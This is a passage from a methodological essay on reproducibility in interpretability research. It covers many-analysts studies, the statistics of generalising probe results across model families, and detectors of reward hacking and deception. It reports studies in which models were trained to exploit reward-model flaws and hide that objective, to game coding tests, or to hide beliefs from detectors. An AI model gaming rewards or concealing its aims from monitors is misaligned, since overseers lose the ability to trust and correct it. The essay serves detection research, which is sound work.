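However, the teams' underlying results were more similar than their yes-or-no answers. *Go Figure*, a paper about how neuroscientists present images, stresses a rarely cited finding from the study. Before the teams applied a cutoff for statistical significance, a large group of them had brain maps that correlated strongly with one another. At least some of the disagreement therefore arose when teams turned similar maps into a yes or a no. For a probe, the equivalent of a brain map is the list of scores it gives to all the answers it is tested on. Two teams' probes could rank those answers almost identically, and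 the teams could still report opposite verdicts because their AUROCs fell on either side of a cutoff.

Teams can also agree when they analyze brain data. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar exercise in optical brain imaging, for which 38 individuals or groups submitted analyses. At least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about a group of participants.

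In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to trace disagreement to particular decisions. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as pensions and health care, using survey data from 31 countries. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12. The flip rate is 0.55, out of a maximum of about 0.67 for three possible conclusions.

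The researchers cataloged 166 decisions in the teams' work, 59 of which were made by only one or two teams. The other 107 explained only 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results. Adding the teams' characteristics and the conditions of the study still left 95.2% unexplained. Any difference between two analyses of the same data has to come from some decision, so the results weren't random. But the decisions may combine in ways that a simple statistical model misses, and many were too small for anyone to record.

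For comparison, Breznau and colleagues built a multiverse of 2,304 models, in which 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. The results of these models were more predictable than those of the real teams, probably in part because the models differed only in ways the researchers had chosen.

The teams also interpreted their numbers differently. The share of a team's estimates that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. A claim map like those used in multiverse analysis would remove this source of disagreement, because it applies one rule to every team's results.

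These three studies might exaggerate the problem if their organizers picked questions that were unusually hard to settle. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, addressed this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. They took one claim from each and had at least five analysts retest it on the original data. In total, 457 people produced 504 reanalyses.

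In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five analysts would have agreed for only about 22 claims. So some claims were much more robust than others.

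Effect sizes varied more than the conclusions did. Aczel and colleagues measured them with Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates came within 0.05 of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 versus 0.43 in the original studies. This could mean that the original researchers favored analyses with larger effects, that the new analysts favored smaller ones, or both.

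Nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational studies. Comparing hacked and honest answers is observational, because the researcher doesn't assign which answers are hacks, whereas ablation is an experiment. By analogy, ablation results might depend less on the analyst than AUROCs do, though nobody has tested this.

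The organizers dropped studies whose results they could not reproduce with the original methods, and the analysts could read the original papers. Both probably raised agreement, although some analysts may have wanted to find something new, which would have lowered it.

### When teams answer different questions

The main criticism of many-analysts studies is that some of the disagreement between teams comes from a vague research question. In the blog post *Many analyses*, tpmorris describes how the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl criticized the red-card study for this. They argued that the organizers' question left each team to decide what quantity to estimate. Teams that estimate different quantities can get different results even if they all analyze the data well.

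Auspurg and Brüderl found at least four interpretations of the question in the teams' reports. A claim such as "the reward-hacking signature holds in Qwen" can have a similar range of interpretations.

| Reading | Red cards | Reward-hacking signature |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | Do dark-skinned players get more red cards on average? | Does a detector fitted to Qwen separate hacked from honest answers? |
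| Difference with other things equal | Do they get more red cards for the same conduct? | Does it still separate them when length, wording and problem are the same? |
| Prediction | Is skin tone among the factors that best predict red cards? | Do activations improve on a detector that reads only the text? |
| Exploration | Can an unusual method find something new? | Does any direction in Qwen track hacking? |

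Auspurg and Brüderl then reanalyzed the data using one reading of the question, whether referees treat players differently because of their skin tone. They worked out which variables to adjust for and ran 486 regressions with different defensible combinations. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. Part of that gap might come from using a single grid of regressions instead of independent teams. But the standard deviation was also low, at 0.10, among the ten teams that had clearly chosen the same reading.

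Fixing the quantity made much less difference to the yes-or-no answer. All 486 estimates were above 1, but only 68% were statistically significant, close to the 69% of teams that had found a significant effect. Small differences between estimates can still put them on opposite sides of a cutoff. A study of reward-hacking signatures should therefore fix the quantity and also compare the estimates themselves.

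Consistent estimates can also all be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl point out that the data did not record how many minutes each player played, and they think adjusting for omitted factors like this could well make the apparent bias disappear. The teams could not test this with any of the 486 regressions. Similarly, if hacked answers are shorter than honest ones in the shared data, every team's probe may detect length rather than hacking.

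*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) raised the objection about vague questions against the immigration study. The data contained several measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from health care to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had meant to imitate the common situation where a researcher starts with a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

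tpmorris reports that Sabine Hoffmann suggested judging the variation among all results that would lead to the same headline, even if they estimate different quantities. This standard is also reasonable for signature claims, because someone who reads that a signature appears in three model families may not know which question the researchers answered. A study could measure this vagueness separately by having each team write down how it would test the claim before giving every team the same precise question.

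Auspurg and Brüderl's later paper, *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science by many-analyst studies* (2024), recommends ways to learn more from such studies.

### AI agents as analysts

Recruiting dozens of human teams takes months or years. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents instead. They gave agents three datasets: the red-card records, a randomized trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programming tasks take, and survey data on television news and political views. The agents used four language models from 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. Each agent wrote and ran its own code, then reported an estimate and whether the data supported the hypothesis.

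The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset, but the estimates still varied widely. On the survey data, they ranged from negative to positive.

Because agents follow instructions, the researchers could also vary the analyst's attitude while keeping everything else fixed. They used a neutral prompt, one that called the hypothesis implausible, one that called it plausible, and two that told the agent to search for supporting results. From the most skeptical prompt to the strongest instruction to find support, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the survey data and by 66 on the programming trial. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

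Asking an agent to "find the reward-hacking direction in Qwen" presupposes that there is one and could encourage the agent to keep trying layers and tokens until something works. It would be more neutral to ask whether such a direction exists. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompt along with the code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also audited every run for invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and other serious faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The audit rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instruction to find support and 23% of those with the neutral prompt. Removing the rejected runs reduced the effect of the prompts but did not eliminate it.

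Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may favor the same conventions and share blind spots from their training data, so a large number of agents may not amount to a large number of independent analysts. The four models they used came from only two developers, and one of the four was also the auditor. If every agent averages activations over the whole answer because most published code does so, a thousand runs could agree without any agent trying only the last four tokens. Agents can cheaply show that a result is fragile, but their agreement is weaker evidence that it is robust.

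Agents may be most useful for checking how completely a paper describes its methods. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written methods of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in whatever the description left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the missing details mattered little. To repeat this with a signature paper, agents would need the stored activations and the methods section. A wide spread of AUROCs would mean that the paper had left out a choice that affects the result.

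### The nearest exercises in interpretability

Interpretability researchers sometimes learn only from later papers how their choice of method affected their results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave conflicting explanations of how a neural network performs group operations, a generalization of arithmetic. In 2025 a third paper showed that both explanations were partly right and that they couldn't be compared directly because the methods differed. Until then, a reader of only one of the first two papers would have had little reason to doubt it.

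Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers can review published work continuously. It would collect replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms that now tend to get lost in forum threads and private messages. Researchers would use this material to agree on guidelines, such as running every method on an untrained network. The platform would also track which claims depend on which evidence, so that a failed experiment would cast doubt on every claim that relies on it. It would need many active users to work.

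Continuous review and many-analysts studies provide different evidence. A reviewer starts from a published analysis and looks for faults in it. Teams in a many-analysts study work without seeing one another's results, so the spread of their results shows how much the first analysis depended on who did it. A review platform would be a good place to run such a study, since it could host the data and the submissions.

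The nearest thing to a many-analysts study of misbehavior in a language model is Anthropic's auditing game. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model to find its hidden objective.

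As in a many-analysts study, several teams examined the same model using their own methods. But the organizers knew the answer and were testing whether the teams could find it. The game did not measure how much analysts' estimates of one quantity vary. It also involved only one model, and a team could make progress through clever prompting, without reading any activations. The outcome was therefore evidence about auditing methods in general, not about whether a particular signature holds across model families.

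Sheshadri and colleagues built an open version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B but did not run a game on it. Two prompting techniques that had revealed information about the hidden objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model almost always failed on the Llama version. The training also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the model family alone, but it shows that a method's success on one model can be a poor guide to its success on another.

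The researchers also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that activates when the Llama version exploits a reward-model flaw. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms. They don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective. Because the model and its training data are public, independent teams could test this candidate signature now.

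### How a test of a reward-hacking signature could work

No many-analysts study of a reward-hacking signature appears to have been published. One could run as follows:

1. The organizers collect answers to the same programming problems from models in several families and label the shortcuts. They release the transcripts, labels and activations for some families and keep the other families back.
2. Each team develops a recipe on the released families. It submits the code, a description of the method and a sealed prediction of how well the recipe will work in each held-out family.
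3. The teams rate one another's methods from the descriptions, before anyone sees the results.
4. The organizers refit each recipe in the held-out families on half of the problems and test it on the other half. They then publish the scores for every answer.

All the teams would answer one fixed question, such as "When a model from a new family attempts a shortcut, how much better is your detector than a standard text detector at ranking that answer above honest answers to the same problem?" The question would fix what counts as a hack, the comparison, and whether the detector is refitted or frozen. Each team could still choose its own layers, tokens, features and classifier. In a frozen version, the organizers would release only unlabeled ordinary text from the new family, and the teams would have to submit a finished detector with its threshold.

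**Sharing the data.** *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how teams in the brain-imaging study received the raw scans and could also use a preprocessed version. The organizers could likewise offer both raw and averaged activations, along with the code for computing activations from the open models. At two bytes per number, the raw activations for 2,000 answers of 1,000 tokens from Qwen3-8B would take up about 590 gigabytes across all layers. Averaging over tokens would reduce this to about 0.6 gigabytes, but teams using that version could not choose which tokens to analyze.

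Sealed predictions would show whether analysts can tell in advance where a signature will hold. If they expect an AUROC of 0.95 in a new family and get 0.70, their confidence about other untested families deserves less weight. The organizers could also have teams rate the suitability of each other's methods from 1 to 7 without seeing the results, as Silberzahn and colleagues did. In earlier studies such ratings did little to explain the results, so they would be a poor way to choose which result to trust. The ratings could still show whether teams disagree even when they use methods that most of them consider sound.

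**Controls.** As in the auditing game, the organizers could include a case where they know the answer. For example, they could secretly shuffle the labels in one of the released datasets and ask the teams whether it contains a signature. Any team that said yes would have mistaken noise for a signature. The organizers could also ask a separate team to run a multiverse analysis of the released data without seeing the other submissions. If the other teams' results fell well outside the range of results from that analysis, researchers would know that a multiverse from one team is a poor substitute for many analysts.

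A many-analysts study would give only a rough estimate of how often analysts agree. If 70% of all competent teams would find that the signature holds, the share in a sample of 30 teams would usually be within about 17 percentage points of that. Ten analysis choices with two options each give 1,024 possible analyses, so 30 teams would also leave most of them untried. AI agents could try many more, preferably using models from several developers, with a different model as the auditor.

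Every team would also have to work with the organizers' choices of problems, prompts and judge. tpmorris notes that a study's design choices, which many-analysts studies usually leave out, can matter more than its analysis choices. Two groups could collect the answers separately, so that a flaw in one set of prompts would not affect all the results. Adding teams, like adding specifications, would not make up for a shortage of models.

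## How many models and families a claim needs

A claim that a signature appears "across model families" also covers families that nobody has tested. The tested models are a sample, and a small or lopsided sample supports only a weak claim about the rest.

Psychologists have made the same kind of mistake with their experimental materials. Yarkoni (2020) points out in *The Generalizability Crisis* that researchers usually treat their participants as a random sample of people but treat the words, pictures or videos they show as if no others existed. In one replication project Yarkoni discusses, dozens of laboratories showed their participants the same video. Recruiting more people gave a more precise answer about that video but no information about any other. In a probe study, the scored answers are like the participants and the model is like the video. Scoring 10,000 more of Llama's answers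 narrows the interval around Llama's AUROC but leaves the result in the next family as uncertain as before.

Which models a claim covers matters as much as how many are tested. If a claim covers only a fixed list of current families, researchers could test them all and would need no statistical inference. Most claims also cover future models or closed models whose activations outsiders can't read. Researchers also rarely choose models at random. They use popular open models that fit on their hardware, so the calculations below are somewhat optimistic.

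### Three successes out of three

Suppose a signature holds in a share $p$ of all families, and a researcher tests $k$ families drawn independently. The chance that it holds in all of them is $p^k$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

If a study tests three families, a signature that holds in only 37% of all families would still succeed in all three about once in every 20 studies.

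| Families tested | Families where the signature holds | 95% lower bound on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 5 | 4 | 34% |
| 14 | 14 | 81% |
| 14 | 13 | 70% |
| 22 | 21 | 80% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |

A lower bound of 80% on the share of families where the signature holds requires 14 successes in 14 families, or 21 in 22 if one fails. This bound is a worst case rather than a best guess. Three successes in three families would occur half the time if the signature held in 79% of families, but three results can't distinguish 79% from 37%.

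If one accepts that Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor succeeded on Qwen, Llama and Falcon, their result is three out of three. Even the 37% lower bound on the success rate would be too high if any failures went unreported. If a team tries five families and publishes only the three where its method worked, the correct count is three out of five.

### Several models from one family

Testing more sizes of Llama adds less information than testing new families, because models from one family tend to give similar results. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two models from the same family. With $n$ models in families of $m$ models each, the effective sample size is

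$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family, are equivalent to about 4.3 independent models (12/2.8). If the signature holds in all 12, the earlier formula gives a lower bound of 78% when the models are treated as independent, but roughly 50% when 4.3 is used instead of 12.

Adding more sizes from the same families hardly helps. As the number of models per family grows, the effective sample size for three families approaches 3/0.6, so no number of Qwen, Llama and Falcon models would count as more than five. Six models from six independent families would count as six, with half as many models to test as the original 12.

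The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. The correlation has to come from data, and it can differ between detectors and between behaviors.

### Why families resemble one another

Even models from different developers are not fully independent. Most developers train on large amounts of the same public web text. They also train on one another's output, a practice called distillation. For example, a study that tested the Qwen and Llama models distilled by DeepSeek would be testing two models trained on text from the same model, R1. Developers also copy designs, and Llama, Qwen and Mistral models encode word order and rescale activations in much the same way.

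Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, measured how closely models are related, using a method from population genetics. They gave each model the same fragments of text and recorded how it continued them. In their analogy, a fragment $g$ is a gene and each continuation $a$ is a variant of that gene. The similarity of two models is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

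and the distance between them is $-\log S$. Suppose that there is one fragment with two possible continuations. A model that picks them 80% and 20% of the time has a similarity of 0.94 to a model that picks them 60% and 40% of the time, but only 0.35 to one that picks them 10% and 90% of the time.

The researchers applied this to 111 open and 45 closed models and drew family trees from the distances. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the tree matched the known history exactly. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. But Pythia, OPT and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, even though they come from three different organizations. All three had trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Models from different developers can therefore belong to the same family. OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B, for example, have different makers, but both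 are further-trained copies of Mistral 7B.

Distances like these could help a researcher choose models that are far apart or decide which ones to count as one family. But they are based on what models write, and two models with similar output could still represent hacking differently.

Other studies measure relatedness by checking whether models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, perhaps partly because some answers had leaked into the training data. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.59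 on numerical estimation questions, which makes 30 models equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

The results of these studies conflict on how much the family itself matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they had the same provider, the same architecture or similar sizes. It also found that more accurate models share more errors even across providers, so families may become less independent as models improve. In the estimation study, however, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families.

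None of these correlations can go directly into the formula for signatures, because they concern errors on individual questions, where a hard question or a wrong answer key can make every model fail at once. Whether a signature holds in a family is a different outcome, and nobody seems to have measured its correlation between families. Adding a moderate correlation of 0.3 between families would reduce the effective sample size of the 12 models above from 4.3 to 2.3.

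How much that lower number matters depends on which models the claim covers. If the claim is about language models trained on web text, any effects that web text has on all of them are part of the claim. If it extends to future models trained differently, the tested families are a poor guide because they share a training history.

### Predicting the result in a new family

Counting successes throws away information, because an AUROC of 0.81 and one of 0.99 may both count as a success. A mixed-effects model uses the scores themselves. For model $m$ from family $f$ on task $t$, it could be

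$$y_{fmt} = \beta_0 + (\beta_1 + b_f)\,s_m + u_f + v_t + w_{ft} + e_{fmt}$$

Here $s_m$ is the number of doublings in size from a reference size, such as 8 billion parameters. The average score at the reference size is $\beta_0$, and the average change per doubling is $\beta_1$. Each family has its own level, $u_f$, and its own size trend, $b_f$. The term $v_t$ is the difficulty of the task, $w_{ft}$ is how unusually well or badly a family does on that task, and $e_{fmt}$ is the residual. The score $y$ should be a transformed AUROC, such as $\log(\text{AUROC}/(1-\text{AUROC}))$, because AUROC can't go above 1.

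The model is "mixed" because it treats $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ as fixed numbers and the family and task terms as random draws. It estimates how widely those draws vary, which a reader needs to know to predict results for an untested family.

The right summary is a prediction interval, which gives a range for one new family. A confidence interval gives a range for the average over families, and it can be narrow even when individual families differ a lot. With one score per family, an average of $\bar{y}$ and a standard deviation of $s$ across $k$ families, the 95% prediction interval is

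$$\bar{y} \pm t_{k-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

where $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier that grows when there are few families. Suppose that a signature has AUROCs of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96 in three families. The results look consistent, but the multiplier is 4.3 and the interval runs from 0.78 to the maximum of 1. With 14 families and the same average and spread, it would run from 0.86 to 1. Three families also reveal very little about the spread itself. The true standard deviation could plausibly be half the measured one or six times as large.

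Real data show the same difference between the two intervals. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models in five families, with up to a million labeled examples for each. One task was to tell true statements from false ones. In every family, the probe's error (1 minus AUROC) fell steadily as models got bigger, following

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. But the slope $\alpha$ differed. Each doubling in size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3.

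The average slope corresponds to a factor of 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.94, so probes improve with size on average. The prediction interval for a sixth family is 0.65 to 1.09, so bigger models in that family could be slightly harder to probe, although this happened in none of the five. Counting the two generations of Qwen as one family widens the prediction interval slightly, to 0.65–1.12.

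Predictions within a family were much better. Wu and Wei's formulas, when fitted to a family's smaller models, predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Their probes measured properties such as truth and harmfulness in supplied text, so the slopes for a model's own hacking could differ more.

**Leave-one-family-out testing.** A researcher can also check directly how well a recipe carries over:

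1. Set aside every model from one family, along with any model distilled from it or built on its weights.
2. Use the remaining families to make every choice, including the relative depth, the tokens and the type of classifier.
3. Apply the finished recipe to the family set aside and record the result.
4. Repeat for each family.

Leaving out single models rather than whole families would make the test too easy, because Qwen 14B would help choose the recipe for Qwen 7B. Yax and colleagues left out whole families when predicting benchmark scores from distances between models, because such scores are often highly correlated within a family. Their predictions for the left-out families had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores.

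Whether the detector is refitted or frozen, three families yield only three results, and the bound of 37% still applies.

### What larger comparisons have found

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models from nine developers, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were the activation probes described earlier. The third was a classifier that used log-probabilities to measure how strongly the model leaned toward "yes" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after its answer. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's written reasoning and answer.

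All four detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had requested the lies, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. This average trend did not hold for every detector in every family. Across the four Gemma 4 models, from smallest to largest, balanced accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for the probe that reads the answer. It was 0.76, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.68 for the probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?", so someone who tested only that probe on Gemma 4 would have reported that lies are harder to detect in large models.

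The 31 models include 11 from Qwen, six from Google and five from Z.ai, the maker of GLM. If results from the same developer's models had a correlation of 0.6, a simple average over all 31 would be about as precise as an average over 7.4 independent models, which is fewer than the number of developers. Averaging within each developer first, and then across developers, would raise the equivalent number of independent models to about 11.

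For the probe that reads the answer, however, the correlation looks much lower. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 among the Qwen models, while the developers' averages ranged only from 0.78 to 0.91. An analysis of variance on the individual scores gives a correlation near zero. This estimate is rough because it rests on only nine developers, and the large differences in capability within each developer's line may hide similarities between models in the same family. Still, the result suggests that a model's family can matter less than its capability.

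The other half of the study, on the 13 models trained to hide something, has a much smaller sample. Like the activation probes, the log-probability classifier did far worse on these models. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50, which is chance. GPT-5.5 Pro still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

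All 13 models came from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. They cover seven hidden behaviors but only one family, and one success out of one gives a lower bound of 5% on the share of families where the result holds. The drop is a serious warning about Qwen, but we don't know whether it occurs in other families. Its cause also differs between detectors. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the log-probability classifier and the probe that reads the answer also failed. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training seems to have caused its drop.

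A trend across model sizes can come from the training examples rather than from size itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On plain text, deception probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every size. When the models answered in eight styles, such as pirate slang and Shakespearean English, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and to 0.485, slightly below chance, in the 27B model. This made larger models appear better at hiding deception.

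When the training examples included four of the styles, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four, and the difference between the two sizes disappeared. The researchers conclude that the narrow training data caused the apparent trend, but they tested the broader training data on only two sizes of one family. The scale threshold that Beigi and colleagues reported for PRIME calls for similar caution because only one model falls below it.

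**Trends across families.** *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that awareness of being tested grows with model size along one smooth curve in Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in 11 other models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table gives each model's AUROC for separating test prompts from real-use prompts, measured at its best layer.

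| Family | Parameters | AUROC at best layer | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
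| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

As model size increases, scores rise, fall and partly recover in the Qwen family but fall steadily in Gemma, and the smallest Llama model scores highest of all. A researcher who tested only the 0.5B and 3B Qwen models would have seen scores rise with size. The best layer also varies from one end of the network to the other, so a rule such as "read the layer two-thirds of the way through" would suit few of these models.

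Some of this variation may be noise from picking the best-scoring layer. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers. If they were independent and carried no signal, the best of them would still average about 0.56 with 400 prompts, not far below the model's actual 0.586. The two studies also tested entirely different models, so Manek's results show that the curve is not universal but leave open whether it describes the original four families.

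Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two versions almost perfectly in all five models, but the geometry of the activations differed between families. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations at some layers varied along little more than one dimension. In two Gemma 2 models, they were spread over at least 60 dimensions at every layer. Pythia-1.4B was closer to Llama and Qwen.

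One direction might therefore summarize the difference in Llama and miss much of it in Gemma. But Gemma 2 is the only family on its side of the split, so any peculiarity of that family could explain the split. The training settings also differed, since Zolfaghari adapted more kinds of weights in Qwen than in Llama or Gemma and used different learning rates for Pythia and the smaller Gemma.

Agreement between families can mean very little, as the same study shows. Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished those versions with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in every family. The honesty direction also failed in every family, where its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari reworded the questions.

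Testing more families can still expose detectors that work well on only one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes on answers that models wrote in role-play personas and on persona answers that the researchers supplied. A probe that had been stable on Llama scored only 0.735 on answers Gemma 3 wrote itself and 0.672 on those Gemma 4 wrote, and its score fell to 0.215 on answers supplied to Gemma 4. The study's own probe scored at least 0.900 in all three models, which is encouraging, but they cover only two families.

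### When a family rarely hacks

A comparison needs hacks from every family, and some families produce few. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, had this problem while building a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to hack. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Llama models were significantly worse at finding exploits even when asked.

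The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B were about equally able to hack when a prompt asked them to, each finding about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS was much more inclined to hack, doing so in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

These differences affect how much researchers can learn about each family from a study. Suppose a detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90 in each of three families, with 1,000 answers per family.

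| Share of answers that are hacks | Number of hacks | Approximate 95% interval for the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.77 to 1 |

The 1% row is realistic because Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in about 1% of attempts in *hacktrace* when the prompt did not permit them. A weak result from ten hacks doesn't show that the family lacks the signature.

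When one model family rarely hacks, researchers can collect more answers from it, which is expensive, or use prompts or training to make it hack more often. The second option changes the behavior under study. A model that hacks because the prompt asks for it is following instructions, and a model trained on examples of hacks carries traces of that training. If researchers use these methods on Qwen but not GPT-OSS, a difference between their signatures may come from the methods. Treating both families identically avoids this problem but leaves one with few hacks. Running the comparison both ways would show whether the difference in treatment affects the result.

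Model families also differ in the kinds of hack they find. A family that is bad at finding exploits will mostly find the easy ones, which may also be the easiest to detect. Llama-3.2-3B hacked often in Wu and Tang's experiment, where it only had to overwrite one test function, but it might have found few of EleutherAI's subtler exploits. Comparing detectors on one type of exploit at a time removes some of this difference.

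EleutherAI decided to continue with GPT-OSS, a sensible choice for a group that needs a model that hacks. But if every group does the same, the literature will cover only families that hack readily, and its claims will apply only to them. A study should therefore report the families where it failed to get enough hacks. Suppose a team tries ten families, finds the signature in six and gets too few hacks to judge the other four. Among families that hack readily, six out of six gives a lower bound of 61% on the share that have the signature. For all families, the cautious approach is to count the other four as lacking the signature, and six out of ten gives a lower bound of 30%.

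## What standard a cross-family claim should meet

Researchers have no agreed standard for claiming that a signature holds across model families. The only explicit rule for this kind of evidence seems to be one that Mahale proposed after finding that different defensible analyses of GPT-2 gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior. The rule would let a company file an explanation with a regulator only if enough such analyses agree on it.

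### The filability criterion

A claim is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if its modal share satisfies

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

At a tolerance of 0.10, at least 90% of the specifications have to give the same claim. Mahale's protocol has five steps:

1. List the analytic choices and the options that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the claim map, which has to be fixed code and not a language model.
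3. Run the specifications and compute the modal share and the flip rate.
4. Accept the claim if the modal share is at least $1-\alpha$.
5. Report both numbers, how often each option led to no claim at all, and a breakdown by group of any pooled figure.

Mahale set tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in advance. Even the loosest requires a modal share of at least 80%, and the GPT-2 circuits had 41%.

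A tolerance of 0.20 allows 80% of specifications to give one claim while the rest all give another. Two analysts who each pick a specification at random would then disagree 32% of the time, which is more than the flip rate of 0.20 that Mahale used as the limit for a stable explanation. With two possible claims, about 89% of specifications must give the same claim to stay within that limit, so a tolerance of 0.10 fits it better.

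The rule is meant for the documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Mahale points to the Annex IV items on the system's "general logic" and on the measures that help people interpret its outputs. Mahale also cites Article 86, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* also lists testing procedures, signed test reports and an account of why the performance metrics are appropriate. It doesn't mention circuits or probes, and it doesn't require two analysts to agree. Filability is therefore a proposal for judging evidence, not a legal test. It could become one, because *Article 11* of the Act lets the Commission amend Annex IV in light of technical progress.

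There is some time to settle the question. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028. These rules probably don't cover a developer that monitors its own training runs.

### How a bad claim could pass

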